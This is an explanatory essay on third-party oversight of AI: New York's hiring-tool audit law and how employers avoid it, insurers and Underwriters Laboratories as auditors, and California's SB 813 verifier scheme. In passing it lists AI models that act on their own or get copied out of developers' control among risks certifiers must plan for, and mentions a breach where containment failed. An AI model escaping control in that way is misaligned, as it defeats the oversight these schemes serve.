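The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) bars employers from using a covered tool to screen people for a job or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The law covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar techniques to score, classify or recommend candidates, if the output is used to "substantially assist or replace" the employer's judgement.

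The city's final rule defines that phrase narrowly. A tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached another way. An employer that gives a software score and an interview equal weight therefore needs no audit. A computer must also have determined, at least in part, which information matters and how much. *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) points out that this excludes software whose weights a person set by hand, even if that person meant to discriminate.

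The auditor must not have helped build, sell or use the tool, and cannot work for the employer or vendor or have a financial interest in either. But the employer or vendor still chooses and pays the auditor, as factories did in Gujarat before the experiment.

The auditor's main task is to calculate an impact ratio for each group of candidates:

*impact ratio* = the group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most selected group

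*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women get through to the next stage, the selection rates are 50% and 40%, so the women's impact ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. If the software scores candidates instead of selecting them, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. The auditor repeats the calculation for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for combinations such as Asian women. The law does not require any test for bias by age or disability.

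Under the four-fifths rule, American anti-discrimination agencies treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer whose audit shows a ratio of 0.3 can keep using the tool as long as it posts a summary of the results on its website and tells candidates about the tool ten business days in advance. The notice must explain how to request a different selection process, but the employer does not have to provide one. Other discrimination laws still apply, so a bad result could help a rejected candidate sue.

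The fine is at most $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unlawful use is a separate violation. The city can fine an employer for a missing audit, summary or notice, but not for using a biased tool.

A good ratio can also mislead, because the rules let an auditor combine data from several employers and jobs. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) criticises the city's guidance for obscuring the differences between those employers and jobs.

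| Invented figures | Men selected | Women selected | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 32 of 40 (80%) | 36 of 60 (60%) | 0.75 |
| Job B | 12 of 60 (20%) | 6 of 40 (15%) | 0.75 |
| Both jobs together | 44 of 100 (44%) | 42 of 100 (42%) | 0.95 |

Women do badly in both jobs, but the combined figure looks almost perfect because more of them applied for the job that was easier to get. An employer could publish only the last line and comply with the law.

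### Searching for the audits

For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 Cornell University students look for audits as a job seeker would. In October and November 2023, the students spent up to 30 minutes per employer searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles. The researchers then checked the students' findings and asked the employers whether the search had missed anything. The final count was 18 audits and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

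Most of the employers in the sample hire Cornell graduates, so the results may not hold for restaurants or warehouses. The students also did not apply for jobs, so they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants.

In *Code & conduct*, a report for the Ada Lovelace Institute, Groves (2024) reported about 20 published audits as of March 2024, in a city with roughly 200,000 employers. She takes this as a sign of very low compliance, but the comparison is too harsh because many of those employers are presumably small businesses that don't use such software. Gerchick and colleagues searched for more than a year and had found 116 audits, in 44 reports, by November 2024. They found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies. An industry report says that more than 98% of these companies use software to track applicants, but such software does not always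 score people, and an employer may ignore the scores.

These figures don't show what share of employers broke the law. If an outsider finds no audit, the employer may not use a covered tool, or may use one without having heard of the law. It may still be looking for an auditor, have hidden the audit on an obscure page, or have decided not to publish a bad result. It may also have concluded that its software does not play a big enough part in its decisions for the law to apply. Two employers can use the same product and correctly reach different conclusions, because the software's part depends on how their recruiters use it. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases like these, where the absence of an audit does not tell an outsider whether the employer has broken the law.

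Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Outsiders could not check this claim, because the law does not require employers to explain their reasoning or register the tools they use.

### The audits that employers kept to themselves

Some employers paid for an audit and then did not publish it, according to auditors interviewed for *Auditing Work*. These employers were probably worried about falling short of the four-fifths rule. "Everybody is scared about putting anything out that's below point eight," said an interviewee with experience at a software vendor, because such a result could be grounds for a lawsuit. Other clients preferred to wait and see whether the city would enforce the law.

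The early published results fit this account. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8, the threshold for the four-fifths test, although auditors said many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fail that test. Wright and colleagues also learned of an employer that had taken down an audit with two low ratios. The employer may have stopped using the tool, but it did not answer their questions.

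Gerchick and colleagues later found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of audits. This may be weak evidence against the idea that employers publish only good news, because a full audit contains up to 23 ratios, some of them for very small groups, so one low figure is not unusual. Fleischer-Black's September 2023 trade report, *NYC AI Audit Law*, describes an audit for the insurer The Hartford that covered two jobs with about 140 applications each. Its auditor warned that such small samples could make the ratios "volatile or meaningless". By contrast, Morgan Stanley's audit covered 263,064 applications, and its lowest ratio was 0.903.

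Missing data makes even the good results uncertain. In 83% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues studied, the auditor left out some applicants because their race or sex was unknown. The researchers found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8 under the extreme assumption that all the omitted applicants belonged to one group. When they assumed that the omitted applicants resembled the others, the figure was 28%.

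### How the city looked for violations

The city relies mainly on complaints to find violations. In *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection invites the public to report employers that used a tool without the required audit. But a rejected applicant rarely knows what software an employer used, let alone how much weight a recruiter gave it.

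New York State's Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and judged it ineffective. According to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the test calls the Comptroller's staff made to the city's hotline never reached the department. The department had checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems. Because all 32 had published something, neither review shows how many employers failed to publish a required audit.

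The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and would gain from stricter enforcement. The lack of evidence is a weak argument, since a system that waits for complaints would produce little evidence either way. The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but refused to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about.

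### Why avoidance can be the cheapest choice

Suppose that an employer clearly falls under the law and cares only about money. It will comply when

*C* < *pF* + *L*

where *C* is the cost of complying, *p* is the chance that the city catches a violation, *F* is the fine and *L* is the business the employer can expect to lose if it doesn't comply. Wright and colleagues put the highest possible fine at $547,500 a year, which is $1,500 a day. The law does not make clear whether the city could multiply this by the number of tools or applicants. So far *p* has been low. In mid-2025 Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action at all, and Timko and Schmidt say such actions have been rare.

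*C* includes the auditor's fee and the risk that a published ratio will help someone sue. Wright and colleagues argue that discrimination claims can cost far more than the fine. But the first federal settlement over biased hiring software, in 2023, was for only $365,000. The tutoring company iTutorGroup had used software that automatically rejected older applicants.

The employer can also use lawful avoidance, which means escaping a rule's burden without breaking it. It can have recruiters give the interview as much weight as the software's score, and it can ask a lawyer to confirm that the law no longer applies. In the invented example below, the tool has a poor impact ratio, and the employer thinks there is a 10% chance that the city would catch a violation.

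| Invented figures, $ a year | Comply | Break the law | Avoid it lawfully |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit, legal advice, extra staff time | 40,000 | 0 | 50,000 |
| Expected cost of lawsuits over published results | 100,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected fine | 0 | 55,000 | 0 |
| Expected loss of business | 0 | 20,000 | 0 |
| Total | 140,000 | 75,000 | 50,000 |

If the city caught every violation, the expected fine would rise tenfold to about $550,000, but the cost of avoiding the law would still be $50,000. Better enforcement would therefore deter open violations, but it wouldn't make this employer publish an audit. To do that, the city would have to change who the law covers. Wright and colleagues suggest covering any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, no matter how the employer says it uses the result.

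If the tool were fair, the expected cost of lawsuits would fall to almost nothing, and complying would cost about $40,000, less than avoiding the rule. Employers would then publish good results and avoid the rule when their results were bad. This could explain why the published audits show better results than auditors say are typical of the market.

An employer that avoids the law this way acts legally and may even do some good. The city chose to regulate only heavy reliance on software, so giving recruiters more say is arguably what the rule encourages. But recruiters can be biased too, and nobody has to audit them. Wright and colleagues therefore could not tell whether the law had reduced discrimination, increased it or merely made it harder to see.

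### Ways around an AI rule

Firms in New York most often avoid the audit rule by reading its scope narrowly. Paul White, an auditor at Resolution Economics, told Fleischer-Black that several clients put their audits aside once the final rule came out because, they said, people were involved enough in their decisions for the rule not to apply. Some of these claims are doubtful. Jey Kumarasamy of Luminos Law said recruiters often don't look at all of the lowest-ranked applications. If software ranks 500 applicants and a recruiter reads only the top 30 applications, the software has in effect rejected the other 470 applicants on its own.

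According to one of the lawyers, some companies may have reasoned that they need to show results only to candidates. A company that does this breaks the law, because the rule requires employers to post the summary publicly on their websites.

If a rule has a numerical threshold, a company can design its product to stay just below it. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of AI chips that exceeded certain limits, including a limit on how fast a chip transfers data to and from other chips. Reuters reported the next month that Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, a version of its A100 chip with the transfer rate cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second. The sales were legal until the government tightened the rule a year later.

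A company can also keep a product out of a place whose rules it dislikes. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it used hiring software elsewhere but not for jobs in New York City. AI developers have done this on a larger scale. Meta told Axios in July 2024 that it would not release an upcoming Llama model in the EU, because regulation there was too unpredictable. A company that withholds a product loses sales, so this suits small markets better than large ones. Lawyers told Fleischer-Black that New York was too important for many employers to exclude, and that leaving out its diverse applicants could make a tool's results look worse elsewhere.

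Withholding a product protects local people from harms that come from using it locally. A biased hiring tool can reject only those New Yorkers who apply to an employer that uses it. But if a model helps criminals write malware, withholding it from New York would not protect the city's hospitals from an attacker in another state.

Lobbying can change a rule before it takes effect. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues read the 46 public comments on the last draft of New York's rule. Software vendors wanted narrower definitions and more control over the audits, and one hiring platform proposed replacing the independent auditor with an internal team. Civil-society groups often asked the city to drop the words "substantially assist", warning that employers would use them to declare themselves exempt. Industry wanted to keep the words, and the city did. People who knew how the law was drafted told the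 researchers that vendors and large employers had lobbied to weaken the definition. The law also took effect six months late, and firms did not have to comply in the meantime. The EU has likewise postponed its high-risk duties, so vendors of hiring software will not have to meet them until at least December 2027.

### Saying no to a voluntary audit

Supporters of market pressure can fairly reply that a determined customer can demand an audit whether or not the law requires one. A bank that insists on a SOC 2 report will not accept a lawyer's letter saying that no statute covers its supplier. The bank can also change its demands within a week, whereas a city has to go through a public process to amend a rule.

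But a company without such a customer can decline a voluntary audit even more easily than it can avoid a law. It can do nothing without being fined, whereas an employer avoiding Local Law 144 has to limit the software's influence or find a lawyer to argue that it already has.

Biased hiring software harms job applicants, who have very little market power. The law's supporters hoped that applicants would read the audits and avoid employers with biased tools. But Cornell's students clicked through an average of 19 pages looking for an audit, and often did not find one within their 30 minutes. An applicant who does find a poor ratio may need the job anyway, and has no figures on whether the human recruiters are fairer.

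Employers are in a better position, since they buy the software and can face discrimination claims over it. Vendors seem to respond to this. Five of the first 19 audits that Groves, Metcalf and colleagues found came from vendors, even though Local Law 144 places no obligations on them. These vendors presumably hoped to attract customers. But some of those customers wanted an audit only because the law required one, so the example does not show what the market would do without a law.

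A company that wants the marketing benefit can also look for the easiest audit. Even with New York's fixed formula, auditors have a lot of freedom. One auditor told Groves, Metcalf and colleagues that someone acting in bad faith could easily pick data "that would give stellar results". Another described a client that had no record of applicants' sex and simply assumed that half were women. Some employers had another of their own departments act as the independent auditor.

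The rules allowed auditors to use test data when there was too little real data. Gerchick and colleagues found audits in which the applicants' scores came from a random-number generator. Random scores are, on average, the same for every group, so such an audit doesn't measure how the tool treats real people. They also found that one auditor gave tools a "pass" on various standards, and they could find no published audit in which it gave a failing result.

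In a voluntary audit, the company can choose the criteria as well as the auditor and the data. If its customers ask only whether it has been audited, it has no reason to choose strict criteria, and the audit is open to the same adverse selection as TRUSTe's privacy seal.

### When companies want a rule

Companies do not always try to avoid regulation. Audit firms supported New York's requirement for independent auditors, which brought them business. Some employers did more than they believed the law required. One published an audit with a long disclaimer that the law did not cover its tool, perhaps because it thought publishing was safer than having to prove that later.

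A careful company may also want a law that stops rivals from undercutting it by skipping safety work. In September 2025, Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a California law that requires large AI developers to publish their safety plans, and warned that without such a law, developers might cut back their safety programmes to compete. Anthropic already published such plans, so the law imposed more on competitors that did not. OpenAI has likewise supported compulsory audits.

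Such support may be sincere and still serve a company's interests. A $300,000 audit costs 0.03% of revenue for a company with $1 billion in sales, but 10% for a start-up with $3 million. A large developer could therefore support a rule both because it makes the developer's own safety work affordable and because it keeps small competitors out.

Companies also have a reason to welcome rules that limit their legal risk, but Local Law 144 increases that risk by making employers publish figures that others can use against them in court. Wright and colleagues note that no federal body has offered a safe harbour, which would protect employers from legal claims based on an audit that a local law required. A safe harbour would lower *C* and give some employers that now argue they are outside the law a reason to argue that they are covered. But it would also make it harder for rejected applicants to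 win a case. They would benefit overall only if the audit were strict enough to prevent more discrimination than the lawsuits would have.

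## Underwriters Laboratories and the case for making insurers the auditors

An insurer that covers a company's accidents loses money if it underestimates how dangerous the company is, whereas an auditor paid by the company usually risks only some of its reputation. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) therefore proposes making AI developers buy liability insurance, so that insurers have a reason to check the developers' safety. Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, takes much of his evidence from Underwriters Laboratories (UL), which American fire insurers helped set up in 1894 to test electrical goods.

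### A laboratory above a fire station

Chicago's world's fair of 1893 had miles of electrical wiring near flammable plaster and jute, and its fire insurers considered refusing cover. They brought in William Merrill, a young electrical engineer, to inspect the wiring, and issued policies partly because of his inspections, according to Underwriters Laboratories' authorised history, *Engineering Progress* (2016). The next year he opened a testing laboratory above a fire station. UL Research Institutes' *Our History* lists the laboratory's resources as two employees, $350 of equipment and modest support from two regional associations of fire insurers.

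The insurers had to price coverage for buildings full of new devices, and they had to pay if a faulty switch burned down a warehouse. In *A Symbol of Safety*, a book whose copyright UL held, Brearley (1923) wrote that the insurers founded the laboratory "for purposes of pure self-interest".

Weil says UL earned its authority in the decades when it answered to insurers, who paid for its mistakes. This is broadly right, but manufacturers were already paying for the tests. Schulte (2011), in *Fire Protection History-Part 49*, reproduces a 1912 speech by the president of the National Board of Fire Underwriters, the insurers' national association. The president said the board had paid for UL's buildings and took no rent or dividends, while inventors and manufacturers paid for tests of their own products. In 1917 UL separated its finances from the board's and began to fund itself from manufacturers'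 fees.

UL therefore used a form of the client-pays model even in its early years. But insurers would lose money on claims if they trusted a bad label, so they had good reason to watch the laboratory, and they kept the power to do so. Councils that included many prominent insurers reviewed the engineers' findings before a product got its label. From 1921 to 1938, a manager at the Hartford Fire Insurance Company chaired UL's board.

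### Why the mark kept its value

Manufacturers paid for a test even if their product failed, as about half did around 1916. UL had some reason to be lenient, since manufacturers also pay a small fee for each mark they put on a product, as Mises Daily notes. But it could be strict even with popular products. Electric irons sold well from 1912, but early models often started fires, and UL did not list one until 1926, according to Wernick's *Underwriters Laboratories, Inc*. Brearley writes that when a manufacturer gave four engineers a thousand-dollar watch each after his device passed, UL's president made him take the watches back.

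A good sample proves little about the thousands of copies made after it, so UL also sent inspectors to factories. One manufacturer thought the visits were unnecessary because his own rules were stricter than UL's. The inspectors found that some of his plants were ignoring those rules and that his inspectors were not rejecting defective products. He needed three years to fix these problems. AI auditors face a similar problem when a developer changes a model after the test.

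Much of the demand for labelled goods came from people who had to satisfy an inspector. Brearley explains that contractors had to follow an electrical code, and that the city's and the insurer's inspectors both looked for UL's label because they could not test the rubber around a wire themselves. Contractors therefore wanted labelled goods, and dealers preferred to stock them. At a Brooklyn auction in 1922, a case of electrical receptacles sold for $10 a hundred after the auctioneer assured dealers that the goods were approved. The buyer then found that they were not on UL's list, and when the auctioneer put them up again, the best bid was $4.

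Governments also gave UL's tests a formal role. The Bakersfield Municipal Code lets the city's chief electrical inspector accept a UL listing as initial evidence that equipment meets local rules. In 1988 the federal workplace-safety agency recognised UL as a testing laboratory for certain workplace equipment, but required it to apply for renewal after five years (OSHA, 1995). UL insists that it does not approve products and that approval is the authorities' job. It once suspended a lock's listing because the manufacturer had told its sales representatives that the lock was "UL approved".

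UL was better at finding the dangers that fire insurers paid for than at finding others. Its first official test, in 1894, found that a type of asbestos paper was fireproof, though unsuitable as electrical insulation. UL acknowledges that its work later helped make asbestos popular in homes and schools. Asbestos saved many people from fires but proved deadly to people who inhaled it, a harm that fire policies did not cover. AI insurers are likely to overlook harms outside their policies in a similar way.

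### Why Weil wants insurers to do the checking

Weil argues that UL can test honestly even though manufacturers pay for the tests, because the people who buy electrical goods are usually the people those goods might hurt. A family buying a toaster, for example, wants one that won't start a fire. Much of the harm from frontier AI would instead fall on people other than its customers, so he thinks customers' demand for safety is too weak.

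UL's history suggests that customer demand was also too weak to make some electrical goods safe. People rarely chose the wiring in the buildings where they lived, and a fire could spread to the neighbours. Electrical codes and insurers' inspectors protected people whom customer demand did not. This supports Weil's conclusion, but suggests that law deserves more of the credit for UL's success than he gives it.

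Weil's comparison with cars fits AI better. Nearly every American state requires car owners to carry liability insurance, which pays people whom the car injures. Insurers therefore lose money when a car hits a pedestrian, even though the pedestrian bought neither the car nor the policy. This gives insurers a financial reason to want cars tested, and they fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which rates cars on how well they avoid such crashes.

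Under several proposals, AI developers would hire independent verification organizations, private auditors that a government licenses. Weil expects these auditors to be lenient with their clients, as credit-rating agencies were. An insurer could employ the same specialists, but it would have to pay for their mistakes. It would lose money on claims if it charged too little and lose the developer to a competitor if it charged too much.

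### How compulsory insurance would work

Under Weil's scheme, the government would set the minimum cover that developers must carry in different circumstances and check that insurers could pay their claims. He thinks officials could do both without judging which AI models are safe, but that seems too optimistic. To choose between a minimum of $500 million and one of $50 billion, they would need some idea of how much harm a model could do. They would also need to judge whether an insurer held enough money, because one with little capital could attract developers by charging too little, then go bankrupt after the first disaster.

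Insurers would base premiums on facts they could observe before any accident, such as the computing power used in training, safety test results and how widely the developer's models are used. They would charge more when the evidence was unclear, so a developer could save money by letting outsiders examine its systems.

Policies would typically last a year and cover the developer's whole operation. The insurer would reassess the risk early if the developer started training a new frontier model, if a model showed abilities beyond those already evaluated, or if the developer released a model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run the model on their own computers. Ordinary updates would not need a new policy, but the insurer would keep monitoring the developer and could make cover conditional on fixing problems. Weil would also require insurers to disclose their risk assessments and would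 hold them liable for false ones.

Take again the company that declined to spend $1 million a year on safeguards that would halve the 1% annual chance of criminals using its AI assistant for a $4 billion attack on hospitals. Suppose the law now makes the company liable for such attacks and requires it to carry $500 million of cover. The insurer adds 20% to its expected claims for costs and profit:

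*premium* = 1.2 × *p* × *C*

Here *p* is the annual chance of an attack and *C* is the insurer's payout, which the policy caps at $500 million.

| Invented figures, $ million a year | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Expected claims | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| Premium | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| Cost of safeguards | 0 | 1.0 |
| Total cost to the company | 6.0 | 4.0 |

The safeguards save the company $2 million a year, so it installs them even though its customers don't care. Liability without insurance would not have persuaded a company with only $100 million to lose. But the premium falls only if the insurer believes the safeguards work, so the insurer has to audit them or hire someone who can.

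### Catastrophes larger than any insurer's capital

The insurer in the example would pay only $500 million of the $4 billion in damage, and it would charge the same premium if an attack cost $4 trillion. Suppose the company's model also has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a $4 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm is $400 million a year, but this danger adds only $60,000 to the premium. A company that cared only about its premium would not spend more than that to remove the danger.

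Weil accepts that insurance does not solve this problem. He notes that COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and says no private pool of capital could cover an AI catastrophe of that size. He concedes that an insurer has no more at stake in such risks than a paid auditor does. He therefore wants to keep public oversight of these risks and add other financial measures.

One option is to make all frontier developers share the cost when one of them causes a catastrophe. American nuclear operators already do this under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which lets the government charge the operators of every licensed reactor after an accident at any of them. Sharing the cost would make more money available to compensate victims and give developers a reason to care about their rivals' safety. But a developer may have no way to make a rival more careful, and the developers together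 could still be unable to pay.

Weil also suggests a public backstop, in which the government pays part of the largest losses. The federal terrorism-insurance programme does this for losses up to $100 billion a year, a limit that Congress could change for AI. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, give another reason for one. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, insurers stopped offering terrorism cover, which halted construction and grounded aviation. An AI catastrophe with about $100 billion in direct damage could cost the economy several trillion dollars if it set off a slowdown and insurers again withdrew. A backstop would help victims and businesses, but it could make developers less careful if they did not have to pay for it.

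Weil's third measure is punitive damages for near misses. If a developer's practices nearly caused a catastrophe, a court would make it pay far more than the actual damage. Suppose the $4 trillion danger also led to one successful near-miss lawsuit every ten years. Damages of $4 billion per lawsuit would cost the developer an average of $400 million a year, equal to the catastrophe's expected annual harm. The developer would face this cost before a disaster bankrupted it. However, the court would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that had never happened to set the right amount, and the developer would need to be able to pay.

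Weil adds that many precautions against ordinary losses, such as protecting models from theft, containing them during tests and monitoring what AI agents do, also reduce extreme risks. He points to a July 2026 breach involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, in which safeguards and containment failed. This overlap is a good reason to insure smaller losses, but it is incomplete. For example, stopping a model from explaining how to make a dangerous virus would do little to reduce claims for deleted files or leaked data, so it might not lower the premium much.

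### Pricing AI without a record of losses

Insurers usually estimate future claims from past ones, but they have few past claims for frontier AI. Weil replies that insurers covered satellite launches before they had any record of satellite losses, and nuclear reactors before one had melted down. Insurers need only a price at which they are willing to offer coverage, and they can set it high when they have little evidence.

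Trout and colleagues expect the data problem to last. They write that the length of tasks AI agents can complete on their own doubles about every four months, so claims data soon describe outdated systems. They suggest using tests of current systems instead. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) similarly estimates losses based on an agent's observed behaviour, where a business uses it and what that business's customers could lose.

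Losses that happen together are harder to handle, because insurers depend on most clients not claiming at the same time. Trout and colleagues report that three companies provide the models behind more than 80% of AI deployments. A fault in one model could therefore harm thousands of businesses at once. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the clearest new problem that AI poses for insurers.

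Trout and colleagues recommend that, for now, policies for businesses using AI exclude losses caused by failures at the model provider. Under Weil's scheme, the provider would need its own liability cover, so a single policy could end up covering many of these losses. That policy's insurer would at least have a strong reason to inspect the provider.

If no insurer would sell the required cover, compulsory insurance would become a ban. Weil argues that the system is working when a developer has to slow down because it cannot afford the premium for its practices. That makes sense if the premium reflects the danger. But insurers that refuse cover because they have no data have not found the developer dangerous, so they would stop careful developers as well as careless ones.

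### What insurers sold and refused in 2026

Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, using mostly public material from insurers, regulators and the trade press. Fourteen of the 26 explicitly covered some AI losses. For example, Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018, and Armilla launched liability cover with backing from the Lloyd's market in 2025. Another six were actual or expected exclusions, including standard wording from Verisk that removes cover for claims arising from generative AI. The remaining six were older kinds of policy, such as cyber insurance, that may cover an AI loss without clearly addressing it. The study records what insurers say publicly, and a product that advertises AI cover may still not pay a particular claim.

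Insurers call cover under the older policies "silent", and Trout and colleagues say that most of the AI risk insurers carry is silent. Silent cover does little for safety, because an insurer that has not considered a client's use of AI charges careful and careless companies the same.

Insurers have been ending some of this silent cover by excluding AI. In November 2026, *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported that exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies. Erin Kenneally, whose company wants to supply insurers with evidence for pricing AI risk, said insurers were excluding AI from policies faster than they were adding cover for it (Hinton, 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*). The chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh warned that a broad exclusion could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad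 AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

If an insurer excludes AI from a company's policy, the company may buy specialised cover and accept the checks that come with it, or it may go without cover, perhaps without realising it. Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide quickly whether insurers may exclude AI, and to require explicit AI cover from frontier developers that sell to governments.

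### AIUC-1 and the effect of premiums

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that led the work on *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, combines testing and insurance much as the fire insurers did. Its standard for AI agents, AIUC-1, has 50 requirements and is modeled on SOC 2 and Moody's credit ratings, according to TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026). In February 2026 AIUC announced a policy for ElevenLabs, a company that makes AI voice agents. The policy, backed by established insurers, covers data leaks and financial losses from an agent's false statements. These are mainly harms that matter to the businesses using the agents, which already have a reason to demand protection.

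AIUC has less money at stake than an insurer that carries the whole risk. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* says AIUC earns commissions, some of them contingent, on a partner insurer's policies. Contingent commissions usually rise when claims are low, which gives AIUC a reason to be strict, but ordinary commissions reward it for selling more policies. AIUC also writes the standard, carries out technical tests and issues the certificates. The partner insurer has a stronger reason than AIUC to check that the tests are done honestly, just as fire insurers had reason to check UL's tests.

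AIUC's co-founder Rune Kvist told Fortune (2025) that insurance "creates financial incentives to reduce the risk" and that insurers can often require safety measures. His company sells this insurance, and he was describing how it should work. Researchers could test his claim by comparing similar AI companies' safety practices before and after their premiums began to depend on those practices.

Older industries provide some indirect evidence. Trout and colleagues credit the Closed Claims Project, which pooled data from medical malpractice claims, with helping to sharply reduce deaths. Sprinkler manufacturers began to improve their products after UL criticised them in its reports. In both cases people learned what was going wrong, so these examples do not show how much difference premiums made.

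Insurers also cannot use premiums to reward safety work they do not examine. Trout and colleagues report that nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's thought their clients managed AI risk adequately. In a separate survey, only one in five businesses said they had a mature system for governing autonomous agents.

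## Licensed private verifiers: California's SB 813 and Connecticut's pilot

Weil wants insurers to check AI developers because an insurer that misjudges a client loses money. Hadfield and Clark would give the job to specialised private regulators, which would lose their licences if they did it badly. In the regulatory market they propose, the government decides what results it wants, and AI companies must buy oversight from one of several competing regulators that can deliver them. In 2026 California and Connecticut passed measures loosely based on this idea. Both make checks voluntary and offer only a modest reward to companies that undergo one.

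### How a regulatory market would work

For self-driving cars, the government might set a maximum accident rate. To get a licence, a private regulator would have to show that its methods could keep its clients below that rate. Every manufacturer would then have to sign a contract with a licensed regulator, which would make rules, inspect the manufacturer and fine it for violations. The government would count the accidents involving each regulator's clients. If there were too many, it could suspend, restrict or revoke the regulator's licence.

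Manufacturers could choose their regulator and switch between regulators. Hadfield and Clark want regulators to compete on cost and efficiency but not on strictness, since all of them would have to achieve the same result. Suppose one regulator makes each manufacturer spend $10 million a year on track tests, while a rival achieves the same accident rate with $4 million of software that detects risky driving in data from cars on the road. Manufacturers would move to the rival, and the first regulator would have to find a cheaper method or go out of business.

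This profit motive is Hadfield and Clark's main reason for wanting a market. Investors fund AI because they expect a return, but nobody earns a comparable return from developing better ways to oversee it. Hadfield and Clark doubt that government engineers would have the incentives or support to invent such methods. AI companies develop some, but for their own purposes.

Hadfield and Clark also hope that private regulators would work across borders. In one example, seven of them check whether facial recognition works equally well for different groups of people. Three examine the training data, three run statistical tests on the finished system, and one asks jury-like panels to judge test cases. A country that distrusts the panels can license only the other six. A company then picks a regulator licensed in the countries where it wants to sell, and those countries don't have to agree on a common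 rule. Poorer countries could rely on oversight that richer ones pay for, though Hadfield and Clark warn that governments as a whole might then spend too little on it.

Hadfield was an adviser to OpenAI and Clark was a founder of Anthropic when they published the proposal, which would regulate both companies. They did not present it as right for every use of AI.

### Making verification a choice

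The version that reached state legislatures drops the duty to buy oversight. Its main promoter is Fathom, the advocacy group that Freedman runs. Fathom (2026) describes the private bodies, which it calls independent verification organizations (IVOs), as expert-led and says they verify whether AI systems meet safety standards. Dean Ball, a policy writer who advised the White House on AI in 2025, proposed a similar scheme that year. Under his proposal, frontier developers could choose to be certified by private bodies that the government authorises and oversees, and in return would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models.

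Unlike a safety seal, a reward of this kind can give companies a reason to be audited for harms to people who aren't their customers. The company that sold a programming assistant to banks had no reason to pay for a certificate about attacks on hospitals, because the banks didn't care. If hospitals could sue the company, a certificate that protected it from their lawsuits would be worth buying. But that protection would make it harder for hospitals to get compensation for any attack that the safeguards failed to stop.

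### How SB 813 lost its shield

SB 813, a California bill by Senator Jerry McNerney, originally included a partial liability shield. The California Senate Rules Committee's analysis, *SB 813* (2026), lists Fathom as the bill's source, meaning the organisation that proposed it. Under a 2025 version, according to the official summaries collected in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the state's Attorney General would have designated private certifiers for renewable three-year terms. Each certifier would have needed a plan for dealing with severe risks, including cyberattacks, biological and nuclear threats, and AI models that act on their own or get copied out of the developer's control. If a certified model injured someone or damaged property, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim showed otherwise.

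By January 2026 the bill no longer included the presumption. It now proposed a state commission on AI standards and safety to designate the verifiers. Later amendments removed the commission too and gave its work to the existing Government Operations Agency.

SB 813 passed, although some accounts in mid-2026 treated it as dead. The legislative record in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) shows that the Senate approved the final text 37–0 on 30 August and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 9 September. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) records that a companion bill, AB 1405, became law the same day. It creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive.

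The enacted SB 813 is much weaker than a regulatory market. It does not require developers to hire an IVO. It requires the agency to set criteria by January 2028 for designating auditors as IVOs, but not to decide how safe an AI system has to be. The agency must also write procedures for suspending an IVO or ending its designation, for example over conflicts of interest, false statements in its audit reports or lapses in cybersecurity. It has to consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

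Developers that do hire an IVO can pay it directly, as long as they pay a reasonable market rate and the fee does not depend on the result. This rules out an explicit bonus for a favourable report, but the IVO still has a reason to please a client that might hire it again. In Gujarat, that arrangement was enough to produce false readings.

An audit done to one of the standards the agency identifies is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from an AI system. The law does not limit this to audits that the company passed, so a victim's lawyer could try to use a critical audit against the company that paid for it. The same worry led some New York employers to keep their bias audits private, and it could make developers reluctant to hire an IVO.

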